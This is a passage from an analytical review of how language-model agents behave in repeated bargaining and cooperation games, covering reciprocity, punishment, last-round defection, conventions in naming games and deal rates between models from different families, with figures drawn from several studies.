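A simpler agent predicts only the partner's next move and chooses the best reply for that round. Akata and colleagues prompt models to do this with a method called social chain of thought. If both players do so and their predictions become correct, each move is a best reply to the other, so the two moves form an equilibrium of the single round.

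An agent that considers only the current round cannot keep an agreement that requires it to give up a gain now for a reward later. In the prisoner's dilemma, it will defect when it correctly predicts that the other agent will cooperate, because it does not consider the punishment in later rounds.

The limitation is milder in the demand game. Every exact split is an equilibrium of the single round, so an agent that looks one move ahead can keep to 50 and 50 or to 60 and 40. It can also alternate between 70 and 30, provided it predicts each switch. But it cannot hold out for a better split. If it expects its partner to ask for 70, it asks for 30, even when three rounds of deadlock would have brought the partner down to 50.

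Kang tested three procedures on copies of Qwen 3.5-27B: answering directly with the model's usual reasoning switched off, predicting the next move, and planning against a sampled strategy. The model played five games, none of them a demand game. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each further round. Kang ran every combination 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

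By that stage, all three procedures had reached an equilibrium in every run of every game, except that direct answers never reached one in a game about product quality. This was an easy test because mutual defection counted as a success in the prisoner's dilemma. In a harder test, the prompt described one cooperative pattern and told the model to expect its partner to follow it. Planning then kept to the pattern in at least 99.5 per cent of rounds in all five games, and the other two procedures never did. When the models had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations, planning kept to the pattern in 73 to 79 per cent of rounds and the others in at most 15 per cent.

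One of the five games, the battle of the sexes, is close to bargaining because two players must choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Both options are single-round equilibria, so ignoring future rewards cannot by itself explain why next-move prediction scored zero there. The agents may have failed to use what the prompt told them about their partner. Planning succeeded partly because the software around the model supplied a list of strategies and simulated how each would do. Without that help, a model that simply reads a record of demands may do much worse.

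### Concessions and fairness

Concern for the partner's payoff may also guide an agent's next move. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, using agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, the agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. The other was a Cournot game, in which producers choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises.

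In a two-player Cournot example, a player who produces x while the other produces y earns 15x − x(x + y). Both players started at the equilibrium quantity of 5 and earned 25 each. In round two, the first player cut its output to 4, which lowered its own profit to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The second player responded by cutting its output too. By round five, both produced 3.75, the quantity that maximises their joint profit, and earned about 28.1 each.

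Yao and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that fairness was central to it. An agent that did not know its partner's valuation assumed that their valuations were the same, and then tried to equalise their actions. To model this, the researchers added the partner's estimated payoff, weighted by θ, to each agent's payoff and subtracted a penalty for unequal actions, weighted by γ. A rising θ represents growing trust.

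The fitted values are less certain than they look, because each round gives one equation for two unknown weights. The first player's cut to 4 fits θ = 0.4 if γ is zero, as Yao and colleagues assume, but it also fits θ = 0.6 if γ is 1. Much of the agents' behaviour also came from the prompts. Agents moved to the equilibrium when told to maximise their profit in the current round alone, while those told to maximise their total over all rounds changed their moves only slowly. In the resource game, the cooperative prompt told agents that everyone would gain from lower bids, and it recommended signalling with a low bid, matching a low bid and punishing a high one. Agents that then matched each other's low bids were partly following instructions.

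A concession also works differently in the demand game. When the first producer cut its output, the other's profit rose at once. In the demand game, if A lowers its demand from 50 to 40 while B stays at 50, B still receives 50 and 10 tokens go to waste. B gains only if it notices the lower demand in the record and asks for more. It may well do so, but it then has no obvious reason to concede anything in return.

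The form of the record also mattered. In games with more than two players, Yao and colleagues found that the agents cooperated when they could see each player's actions but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. The total was enough for agents to calculate their own payoffs, but it didn't show who had done what, which an agent needs to know to judge fairness or respond to a particular partner.

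### Evidence that models adapt little

Other experiments found much less adjustment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve small open-weight models with published data on people. In the public goods game, four players each received 20 points per round and chose how many to contribute to a shared pot. People tend to contribute about half at first and about 15 per cent after ten rounds.

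Eight of the eleven models with enough data started close to the human level, but none finished there. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change and one contributed less. Gemma 2 9B's contributions rose from 50 to 99 per cent, while Qwen3-14B's stayed at exactly 50. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, none of the twelve models cooperated at a rate in the human range of 20 to 50 per cent, and only three showed the usual decline.

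Rising contributions increased the group's total points, because each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to each of the four players, so the models' departure from human play was not necessarily bad play. Still, the comparison is a reason not to infer how models respond to a record from how people do, even when their first moves agree. The benchmark's bargaining games all lasted a single round, so they provide no evidence about how demands change.

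Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested adjustment more directly, using five commercial models. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5 and exactly 120 units when p is above 0.5, for instance 20 from each player.

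Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive risk, close to 20 units for three of them. Four models also contributed even when the risk was zero, so contributing could only lose them money. When asked separately during the game, several models correctly identified which choice paid more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

The models responded to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted players who each contributed a fixed amount every round, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for four of the models. Risk, including any effect that depended on the partner, explained at most 5 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing once the record showed that the outcome was settled. With partners who gave nothing, Qwen3-235B and Grok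 4.20 each contributed another 11 or 12 units after the target was out of reach.

The models found the best possible reply in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 that reply was the equal share. A model that always kept to an equal share would also have scored well in those games, so they don't show whether the models were adapting to their partners. The same ambiguity arises when two models each ask for 50 tokens in every round of the demand game.

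These findings are compatible with those of Yao and colleagues. Their cooperative prompt included instructions on how to react, whereas Huynh and colleagues' basic prompt did not state the player's goal. When a neutrally worded prompt added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3. It still gave about 20 units at a risk of 10 per cent, so the clearer goal did not make it weigh the size of the risk. Potter and colleagues' prompt for the demand game also sets such a goal, which should discourage pure generosity but may not remove a habit of asking for equal shares.

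### Whether a convention outlives the pair

In the demand experiments of Affonso and of Potter and colleagues, each game starts with an empty record, so any convention two models reach ends with their game. It could last longer if agents kept their memories and met new partners. Researchers have studied this with the naming game, in which two players earn a reward if they choose the same name from a list.

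Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran such games with groups of 24 to 200 agents and published the results in *Science Advances* in 2025. The university City St George's says the program paired agents at random, penalised them when their names differed and then showed them each other's choices. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters and did not know they belonged to a group. Whole groups still came to use the same name. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the groups also developed collective biases that the agents did not show individually.

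Some of this agreement may come from what the models already share. In Bin Tareaf's version, groups of 24 agents chose from ten names, and a convention formed for ten of the twelve models tested. For five models, all of the first twenty pairs agreed on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in a different order, these groups still settled on the same name as before, but they needed 75 to 129 encounters. Originally they had needed 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect a convention. The models therefore shared a preference for a particular name, and the common order of the list had hidden some of the negotiation.

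Bin Tareaf also added agents that always used a name other than the established one. In the seven models for which an estimate was possible, the group abandoned the established name once these agents made up between 20 and 40 per cent of it. In human groups, the figure is 21 to 25 per cent.

Flint (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that group size also affects outcomes, and that its effects are nonlinear and differ between models. The research group NERDS reports that in its naming-game experiments, two groups built from the same model could reach opposite outcomes just because one was larger. The convention two agents reach may therefore be a poor predictor of what a thousand would do.

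Another 2026 study in *Science Advances* used 1,000 agents but did not reward them for agreeing. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports that the agents chose between two meaningless options. Groups of some of the most capable models could still end up making the same choice. This suggests that agents may copy a common choice without a reward, so agreement in the rewarded game may not necessarily come from the reward.

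When two players choose a name, any name they share gives both players the same reward, so neither has a reason to resist the other's choice. In the demand game, however, a split of 60 and 40 favors one player. If two agents have both learned to ask for 60, their demands will add up to more than the prize.

An unequal split can therefore spread through a group only if some marker shows each pair which agent should ask for more, as the colour tags did in the simulations that Weisbuch built on. Without such a marker, 50/50 is the only exact split that lets every agent make the same demand of every partner.

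## Retaliation, forgiveness and the last round

When nothing in the game indicates which player should get more, a player can still try to lower its partner's demands by punishing high ones. In the ultimatum game, a responder retaliates by refusing a low offer. In the demand game, a player retaliates by asking for more than its partner has left, so that neither gets anything. A player forgives when, after retaliating, it goes back to accepting offers or to a demand compatible with its partner's.

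### What a round of punishment costs

Suppose A asks for 60 of 100 tokens in every round and B has been taking the remaining 40. If B punishes A by asking for 50, the demands add up to 110 and neither gets anything, so B loses 40 tokens and A loses 60. If A then drops to 50, B earns 10 more per round than before. B recovers its loss after four later rounds and profits from the fifth, so in a ten-round game B can gain only if it punishes by round five. B would need eight rounds to recover from two rounds of punishment.

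A may also refuse to give way. Suppose A drops to 50 with probability q after one round of punishment, and B goes back to asking for 40 if A doesn't. Punishing in round two, the first round in which B has a record to respond to, changes B's expected total by 80q − 40, so B gains only if q is above one half. If B waits until round five to punish, q has to be above 0.8.

In the ultimatum game, how much a responder loses by refusing depends on the offer. The table assumes a prize of 100 tokens and a proposer who offers 40 in every round after the refusal.

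| Refused offer | Responder loses | Proposer loses | Later rounds needed to repay the responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| 27 | 27 | 73 | 3 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 3 |
| 35 | 35 | 65 | 7 |

A responder who refuses a very low offer loses little, while the proposer loses far more. Slightly low offers are hardly worth refusing.

A responder sees the offer before refusing it, so a refusal always punishes the offer it was meant to punish, but it doesn't tell the proposer how much would have been enough. In the demand game, B must choose its demand before it sees A's. If B asks for 70 and A has already come down to 50, the deal fails even though A has conceded. If B asks for 50, the deal fails only if A is still asking for more than half. A demand for exactly half therefore punishes greed and shows A how to end the conflict.

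Punishment deters only if the partner expects it to continue. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) analyses a simplified game in which one side offers either half or some low amount, and the other demands either half or the low amount. Suppose the low amount is 10 tokens out of 100, and the accepter demands half in round one and then demands whatever the offerer last offered. An offerer who always offers 10 gets nothing in round one and 90 in every later round. Over ten rounds that is 810 tokens, compared with 500 from fair offers. The same offerer would get nothing from an accepter who always demanded half.

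In Mandal and colleagues' model, the game continues after each round with a fixed probability, and its expected length determines which strategies can keep the splits fair. Copying each other is enough in short games, but in longer ones the accepter has to keep insisting on half. With the numbers above, low offers earn more than fair ones against a copying accepter once the expected length exceeds 2.25 rounds, so refusing once and then giving in is a poor deterrent in almost any repeated game.

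### Falling offers in a ten-round ultimatum game

In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated ultimatum game with language models. They used Light Society, their software for simulating large populations, and gave each agent a profile from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Three hundred pairs each played ten rounds over a prize of 100.

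The mean offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. The first-round mean was close to the 41.0 that Guan and colleagues found in a single-round version. The rejection rate rose through the middle rounds to a peak of 19.0 per cent (57 of the 300 pairs) in round seven, then fell back to around 2 per cent (about six pairs) by the end.

Offers and refusals could both fall because proposers learn what each responder will accept. Suppose one responder refuses anything below 20 and another refuses anything below 35. Each faces a proposer who starts at 40, cuts the offer by 5 each round until it is refused, and then returns to the last accepted offer. The proposers end up offering 20 and 35, so the average offer falls from 40 to 27.5. The first responder refuses only in round six and the second only in round three, although neither has changed its standard.

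Responders giving in could also produce much the same averages. In the second pair, the proposer might keep offering 30 despite the refusals until the responder, seeing no improvement, starts to accept.

Alternatively, the responders may have stopped refusing because too few rounds were left to make up the loss. A responder who refuses 27 in the hope of getting 40 in later rounds needs three of them to come out ahead, and round seven is the last with three rounds after it. Rejections began to fall at that point, but this may be a coincidence, since the calculation assumes that offers in round seven were about 27 and that the agents knew when the game would end.

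The record of each pair could help to separate these explanations. If proposers are learning, their offers should rise after a refusal. Responders who are surrendering should accept offers they refused earlier, even if the experimenter hides the number of rounds. Guan and colleagues report the spread of offers and how often responders refused offers of each size, but not the sequence of moves within each pair. They also don't state which model played this game or what information its prompt contained about the number of rounds. Their result establishes that responders ended up with much less than they started with, but calling it learning would be too strong.

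Guan and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with human play, but Mandal and colleagues cite a human experiment in which repeated play with the same opponent promoted fairness. The comparison with people therefore doesn't settle the matter either.

Agents can also become more generous as the record grows longer. In Guan and colleagues' repeated trust game, a sender gets $10 in each of seven rounds and chooses how much to pass on. That amount triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. Both the amounts sent and returned rose over the rounds. Sending more increases the total in this game, whereas every token a proposer offers in the ultimatum game comes out of its own share.

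### Models that refuse badly and punish badly

A rejection rate is hard to interpret unless we know which offers the responder would refuse. Bin Tareaf gave twelve small open-weight models a fixed schedule of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, in single-round ultimatum games. Responders received nothing for refusing in one version and 40 points in the other, where a responder maximizing its points should have refused any offer below 40.

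Only one model, a small distilled version of DeepSeek R1, set its threshold at the 40 points guaranteed for refusing. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B refused practically every offer in the version where refusing earned nothing. A low rejection rate can therefore come from a model that accepts every offer, regardless of what it would earn by refusing. Giving responders the same series of offers early and late in a repeated game would show whether the offers they accept had changed.

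Bin Tareaf also tested whether punishment improves behaviour, in a public goods game with four copies of the same model. After each round, a player could spend 1 point to take 3 from another. This option raised contributions in the human experiment that Bin Tareaf uses for comparison, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment.

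Explicit reasoning may make models less willing to punish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning across six cooperation and punishment games. The reasoning models cooperated less and enforced norms less, and in repeated play, groups with more of them earned less in total. A responder with the same tendency would accept low offers more readily, because each refusal gives up the tokens offered in that round.

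### Reciprocity in cooperation games

The most detailed figures on how current models respond to a partner's previous move come from cooperation games. Affonso pooled results from ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Affonso's label |
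|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays much like tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its partner does. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after its partner defects than after its partner cooperates, which rewards defection.

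The distinction between reciprocators and grudge-holders is less well supported. Affonso labels GPT-4.1 a reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro a grudge-holder, but GPT-4.1 cooperated less often after a defection and should count as a grudge-holder under Affonso's own 3 per cent cut-off. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 8 of 179 rounds that followed a defection and Gemini 3 Pro in about 5 of 181, a difference too small to show that one is more forgiving. Gemini 3 Flash's rate is more reliable because it is based on 1,875 such rounds.

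The measure also doesn't show whether an agent forgives a partner who starts cooperating again. Affonso interprets a rate near zero as a sign of grim trigger, a strategy that never cooperates again once the partner has defected. But tit-for-tat doesn't cooperate straight after a defection either. The two strategies differ only after the partner returns to cooperating, when tit-for-tat resumes cooperating and grim trigger keeps defecting. Gemini 3 Flash's two percentages could come from either strategy or a mixture of the two.

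### A partner that defects once

To tell whether an agent forgives a defection, an experimenter needs a partner that defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the game. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-4, then the largest model available to them, in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the unit of payment made no difference.

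When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. When they told it instead that its partner could sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again in round three. One sentence about the partner changed how GPT-4 responded to the same defection, so its unforgiving play was not a fixed trait.

Continuing to defect also earned GPT-4 more points. Under Affonso's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns 5 points per round instead of 3. GPT-4 may have been punishing its partner or taking the higher payoff, and its moves would look the same either way.

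The demand game separates these motives. Suppose A and B have settled on 50 each and A asks for 60 by mistake in round three. Each loses the 50 tokens it would have received. If A returns to 50 and B keeps asking for more than half as a punishment, both get nothing until B stops. An agent interested only in its own tokens would go back to 50 at once.

Even a mild policy of copying the other player's last demand is dangerous here. If both players follow it, one mistake in round three keeps the total at 110 in every remaining round, and each player loses 400 tokens by round ten. Two tit-for-tat players in the prisoner's dilemma also keep repeating a single defection, but they lose less because they take turns earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round instead of 3.

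### Taking turns

The battle of the sexes, in which two players must make the same choice but have different favourites, is a division problem with no equal split in any single round. In Affonso's version, a match gives 10 points to the player whose favourite was chosen and 7 to the other. Players who alternate between the two favourites average 8.5 points each, so they divide the gains equally over time.

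Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, so the two matched only in every other round. If a match gives 10 points to the player who prefers that option and 7 to the other, GPT-4 scores 50 over ten rounds and its partner 35. Both would have scored 85 if GPT-4 had alternated in step with the program. Changing the payoffs altered which option GPT-4 kept choosing but didn't make it alternate.

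When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 was right from round five onwards, or from round three when it only observed the same sequence of moves. The predictions did not affect its choices until Akata and colleagues required it to predict before choosing. It then began to alternate in round six. The journal version of *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) added human players and reported better scores and more successful coordination with this method, called social chain of thought.

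The gain may depend on the model and the task, since predicting the next move did not help Kang's agents keep to a cooperative pattern in the same game.

Newer models differ widely in how well they coordinate. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that in repeated games of the battle of the sexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched its partner's choice fairly often from the first round and almost always by the end. GPT-4o reached moderate coordination, Mistral Large did worse, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. GPT-4's failure in 2023 was therefore not common to all language models.

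But a pair can coordinate perfectly without taking turns. If one player gives way in all ten rounds, the two earn 100 and 70 points. Affonso's tests included a program that alternates, so the dataset could be used to find which of the 25 models learned to take turns. The paper reports only each model's overall coordination rate, which ranges from 0.62 to 0.85 and includes games where turn-taking plays no role.

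In the demand game, two players can avoid the problem by asking for 50 each. They need to take turns only if they can't divide the prize evenly, for instance because it is a single object or the rules allow only demands of 70 and 30. With only those two demands, each player could choose at random until one asks for 70 and the other for 30, then swap every round. Half of all random pairs of demands add up to 100, so on average there is one mismatched round before the sequence starts. After that, neither player gains by skipping its turn to ask for 30, because 30 is the best reply to an expected 70.

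### The last round

Affonso's figures for the same ten cooperation games also cover the last round, after which players cannot retaliate. People playing a prisoner's dilemma of known length typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
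| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated in about half of the games in round nine but in almost none in round ten. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning also changed, from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to words such as "strategic" and "defect". Claude Opus 4.6 behaved in round ten as it had before.

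Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction. Claude Opus 4.6's 57 per cent cooperation rate in the last round may partly reflect its partners' behaviour, because it played only against programs with fixed strategies, some of which always defect. It usually cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a partner defected. If 60 per cent of its partners had cooperated in round nine, those rates would give 0.6 × 92.8 + 0.4 × 4.5, or about 57 per cent. It may therefore have cooperated to the end with nearly every cooperative partner and with almost none of the others.

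Some models defect in the last round even when doing so earns them fewer points. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more points whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in rounds one to nine, then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Three of the ten models tested defected in this way. They may have learned from text about such experiments that players defect at the end, and copied that behaviour without checking the payoffs.

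This matters for bargaining because the demand game gives no reason to turn greedy in the last round either. The same conduct has very different consequences in the two games, as the table shows for Affonso's prisoner's dilemma and a prize of 100 tokens:

| Conduct | Effect on own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Effect on own payoff in the demand game |
|---|---|---|
| Turning greedy in the last round against a partner who keeps to the agreement | 5 instead of 3 | 0 instead of 50 |
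| Continuing to punish a partner who has returned to the agreement | 5 instead of 3 per round | 0 instead of 50 per round |
| Punishing a partner who is greedy in every round | 1 instead of 0 per round | 0 instead of 40 per round, if the partner asks for 60 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, all three moves raise a player's own payoff in the round it makes them, so a model can look vengeful just by choosing the option with the higher payoff. In the demand game, a player that makes any of these moves forfeits everything it would have received in that round. Affonso's reciprocity rates are therefore weak evidence about how models retaliate over a division, and late defections are weak evidence about what models demand in late rounds.

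One of Affonso's ten cooperation games, the commons dilemma, is close to a division problem. Each player takes up to 50 units from a shared resource. If the total is at most 70, everyone keeps what they took; otherwise, everyone gets nothing. This is the payoff rule of the demand game with a limit of 70. Affonso reports only reciprocity rates combined across the games, so the results don't show whether a model that stops cooperating after a defection also makes incompatible demands after a greedy one.

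A partner that asks for 50 in all ten rounds would directly test how a model behaves in the last round. A model that works out its payoffs should still ask for 50 in round ten, even if, like Gemini 3 Pro, it defects at the end of a prisoner's dilemma. A model that asks for 60 after nine even splits would be following a habit from other games and would lose 50 tokens.

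## Bargaining between models from different families

Agents that bargain for different people will often run on different models. Such pairs may fail to agree more often than two copies of the same model, and when they do agree, one model may regularly get a larger share than the other. The evidence on agreement comes from the repeated demand game and from single negotiations with many turns, while the evidence on shares comes from single negotiations.

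### Similar models earn more in the demand game

Potter and colleagues used their five-round game of dividing a dollar to test whether the match between two models affects what they earn. Their 23 open-weight models come from eight families, and the largest has 72 times as many weights as the smallest. Each model played every other model (253 pairs) and a copy of itself (23 pairs), and each pair played at least four times.

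To measure how alike two models are, the researchers compared how they process text. Each layer of a model turns a text into a long list of numbers. Two models' lists can differ in length, and the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth in the other, so a direct comparison is useless. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the relations between texts instead:

1. The researchers give both models the same texts, for example 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and record each layer's numbers at the end of each passage.
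2. For one layer of the first model, they centre the numbers on their averages and calculate how similar the lists for every two passages are. The result is a table K with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns.
3. They make a table L in the same way for a layer of the second model.
4. They multiply the matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and divide by √(sum of squares in K × sum of squares in L). The score lies between 0 and 1.

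Two models' tables match if both models treat passages A and B as close and C as remote, even if the underlying numbers look nothing alike. Potter and colleagues averaged the score over all pairs of layers. Even copies of the same model score below 1 on this average, because a model's early layers differ from its late ones. Scores ranged from 0.106, for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, to 0.92, for two copies of Microsoft's Phi-4. Models from the same family usually resemble each other, but the Gemma 3 result shows that they don't always.

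The researchers then fitted this equation to the earnings from models i and j:

earnings = α + β × similarity + uᵢ + vⱼ + error

The terms u and v stand for each model's general tendencies. A model that always asks for 80 cents, for example, will earn little with most partners, and its low earnings should not be counted as an effect of dissimilarity. β measures whether similar pairs earn more than expected from their members' usual results.

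With the Wikipedia passages, predicted earnings rose by 29.9 per cent as the similarity between the paired models went from 0 to 1. The rise was 15.3 and 16.2 per cent with two sets of mathematics problems, and 13.7 per cent with questions about common misconceptions. No real pair had a similarity of 0 or 1, so the Wikipedia estimate implies a smaller rise, of about 24 per cent, between the least and the most similar pair.

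When the equation also included the gap between the two models' demands, full similarity added about 44 cents to a player's five-round total. If the slope is much the same without that term, each player would earn about $1.50 in the least similar pair and about $1.85 in the most similar. Players would average $2.50 if they divided every dollar in full, so even very similar models seem to lose about a quarter of the money. Some of that loss may come from unclaimed money rather than failed rounds, so lower earnings don't necessarily mean fewer agreements.

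### What the correlation leaves open

To test whether similar models do better simply because they ask for similar amounts, Potter and colleagues added the gap between demands to the equation. Similarity still had an effect, and the gap had no significant effect of its own. But the gap is a poor guide to success in this game, because demands of 70 and 30 cents are compatible despite being 40 apart, while two identical demands of 60 are not. Since earnings depend only on the demands, similarity must act through them. It might produce more compatible opening demands or help each model anticipate how the other will adjust, but five-round totals can't separate the two.

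Potter and colleagues also controlled for whether the two models were copies of the same model, came from the same family, used the same tokenizer, or differed in size. Similarity remained the strongest predictor, but being copies, sharing a family and differing in size also had significant effects. This test pooled four games, so it doesn't establish that the result holds for the demand game alone.

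The correlation also does not show that similarity causes the higher earnings. Two models that learned from similar text could have both similar internal numbers and compatible bargaining habits. Potter and colleagues treat similarity as an indicator of such hidden factors. The association was strongest for the first third of the layers, which they take as a sign that a shared grasp of words matters.

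Similarity added only 3 to 5 per cent to scores in Potter and colleagues' number-guessing game, but it raised earnings by 30 to 35 per cent in their public goods game. To explain the small effect in the first game, which has a single equilibrium, they offer a version of the idea that similarity matters most when players have to guess which of many equilibria the other has in mind. That explanation doesn't fit the public goods game, where contributing nothing is the only equilibrium of a single round.

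### Deal rates within and between model series

Price haggling measures agreement more directly. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), a buyer and a seller exchanged messages and offers over products such as cameras and drones, and either could quit. The paper is mainly about a feedback method for improving buyers, but it also compares deals within and between model series.

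GPT-4o closed deals more often with GPT models than with Gemini models in four of five markets. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with other Gemini models in every market. GPT-4o Mini did not follow this pattern. The result can't come simply from one series being easier to deal with, because if Gemini models were just more willing to settle, GPT-4o would have closed more deals with them than with GPT models.

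Even so, the individual model can matter more than the match. These were the deal rates of five buyers facing the same seller, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in markets with a single product:

| Buyer | Deal rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% |

The Gemini seller reached more deals with two of the three GPT buyers than with its own copy.

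All of these models are old. When Oh and colleagues tested newer buyers against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller, GPT-5.1 closed 99.6 per cent of single-product deals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 99.8 per cent and a copy of DeepSeek-V3.2 closed them all, so any family effect on these rates would be very small. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models closed only about 90 per cent, so weaker models may still have trouble.

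### Supply contracts between flagship models

Negotiations over supply contracts support the same conclusion. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models. They used a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen.

In the game, a seller makes a product for 30 per unit and a buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units. Because demand varies, the buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them, for about 4,560. Production costs 2,400, so the surplus is about 2,160. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is about 960.

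The players take turns making up to ten offers in total, with messages. Liang and Xu call each offer a round, but this report calls it a turn. No pair bargains again with a memory of its last contract. Each player has a patience factor, which shrinks its profit with every turn after the first. A player with a factor of 0.9 that agrees on the third turn keeps 0.9², or 81 per cent, of the profit's original value. With a factor of 0.4, it keeps 16 per cent.

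Copies of the same model reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, and copies of the same flagship always did. The flagships also played each other in every combination of buyer and seller. All 1,440 of those negotiations ended in a deal, so the true failure rate under these conditions is probably below about 0.2 per cent.

The rules of the game could explain much of the contrast with Potter and colleagues' results. In a negotiation with turns, players can replace a bad offer, while incompatible demands in the demand game forfeit the prize at once. If each offer independently had a one in three chance of success, ten offers in a row would all fail with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent, whereas a single pair of simultaneous demands with the same chance would fail two times out of three. Turns seem to matter more than talk, since copies still agreed 96.4 per cent of the time when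 Liang and Xu removed the messages and left only numerical offers.

But the two experiments also used different models. Potter and colleagues' open-weight models included very small ones, while Liang and Xu's cross-family games used only flagship models. Affonso's 600 demand games between different models, together with the 80 between copies, would allow a comparison of newer models within one game.

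### Agreements that cost the parties money

Players who always reach agreement can still lose surplus by agreeing late or choosing poor contracts. In theory, Liang and Xu's players should agree after 1.25 turns on average, but copies took 2.98. Their contracts captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus, which the patience factors reduced to 66.2 per cent. Flagship models took longer to agree than baseline models (3.25 turns against 2.75) but found better contracts. Before any reduction for delay, flagship models captured 98.9 per cent of the possible surplus and baseline models 91.0 per cent.

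The penalty for delay exists only because the prompt imposes it. When Liang and Xu removed the patience factors, the models took even longer (4.02 turns, compared with 3.39 when both players had a factor of 0.9), and their contracts were about as good.

Accepting a loss-making contract is a more serious failure. Both sides had instructions in their prompts to reject any contract that would lose them money. A buyer would lose money, for example, by paying 4,700 for 80 units it expects to resell for 4,560. Baseline models accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, mid-tier models in 0.6 per cent and flagships in none. GPT-4o Mini accepted one in 36.2 per cent. Most of these contracts lost money for the buyer, who has to estimate revenue under uncertain demand, while the seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs.

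When flagships from different families met, three of the 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three. Its sales captured 91.9 per cent of the possible surplus when GPT-5.2 was the buyer and 94.0 per cent when Gemini 3 Pro was, compared with 98.7 per cent when it sold to its own copy. The payment only divides the surplus, so the missing value comes from orders of the wrong size. Mixing families therefore reduced the surplus captured in these pairings, which a count of agreements alone would not have shown.

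### Who gets the larger share

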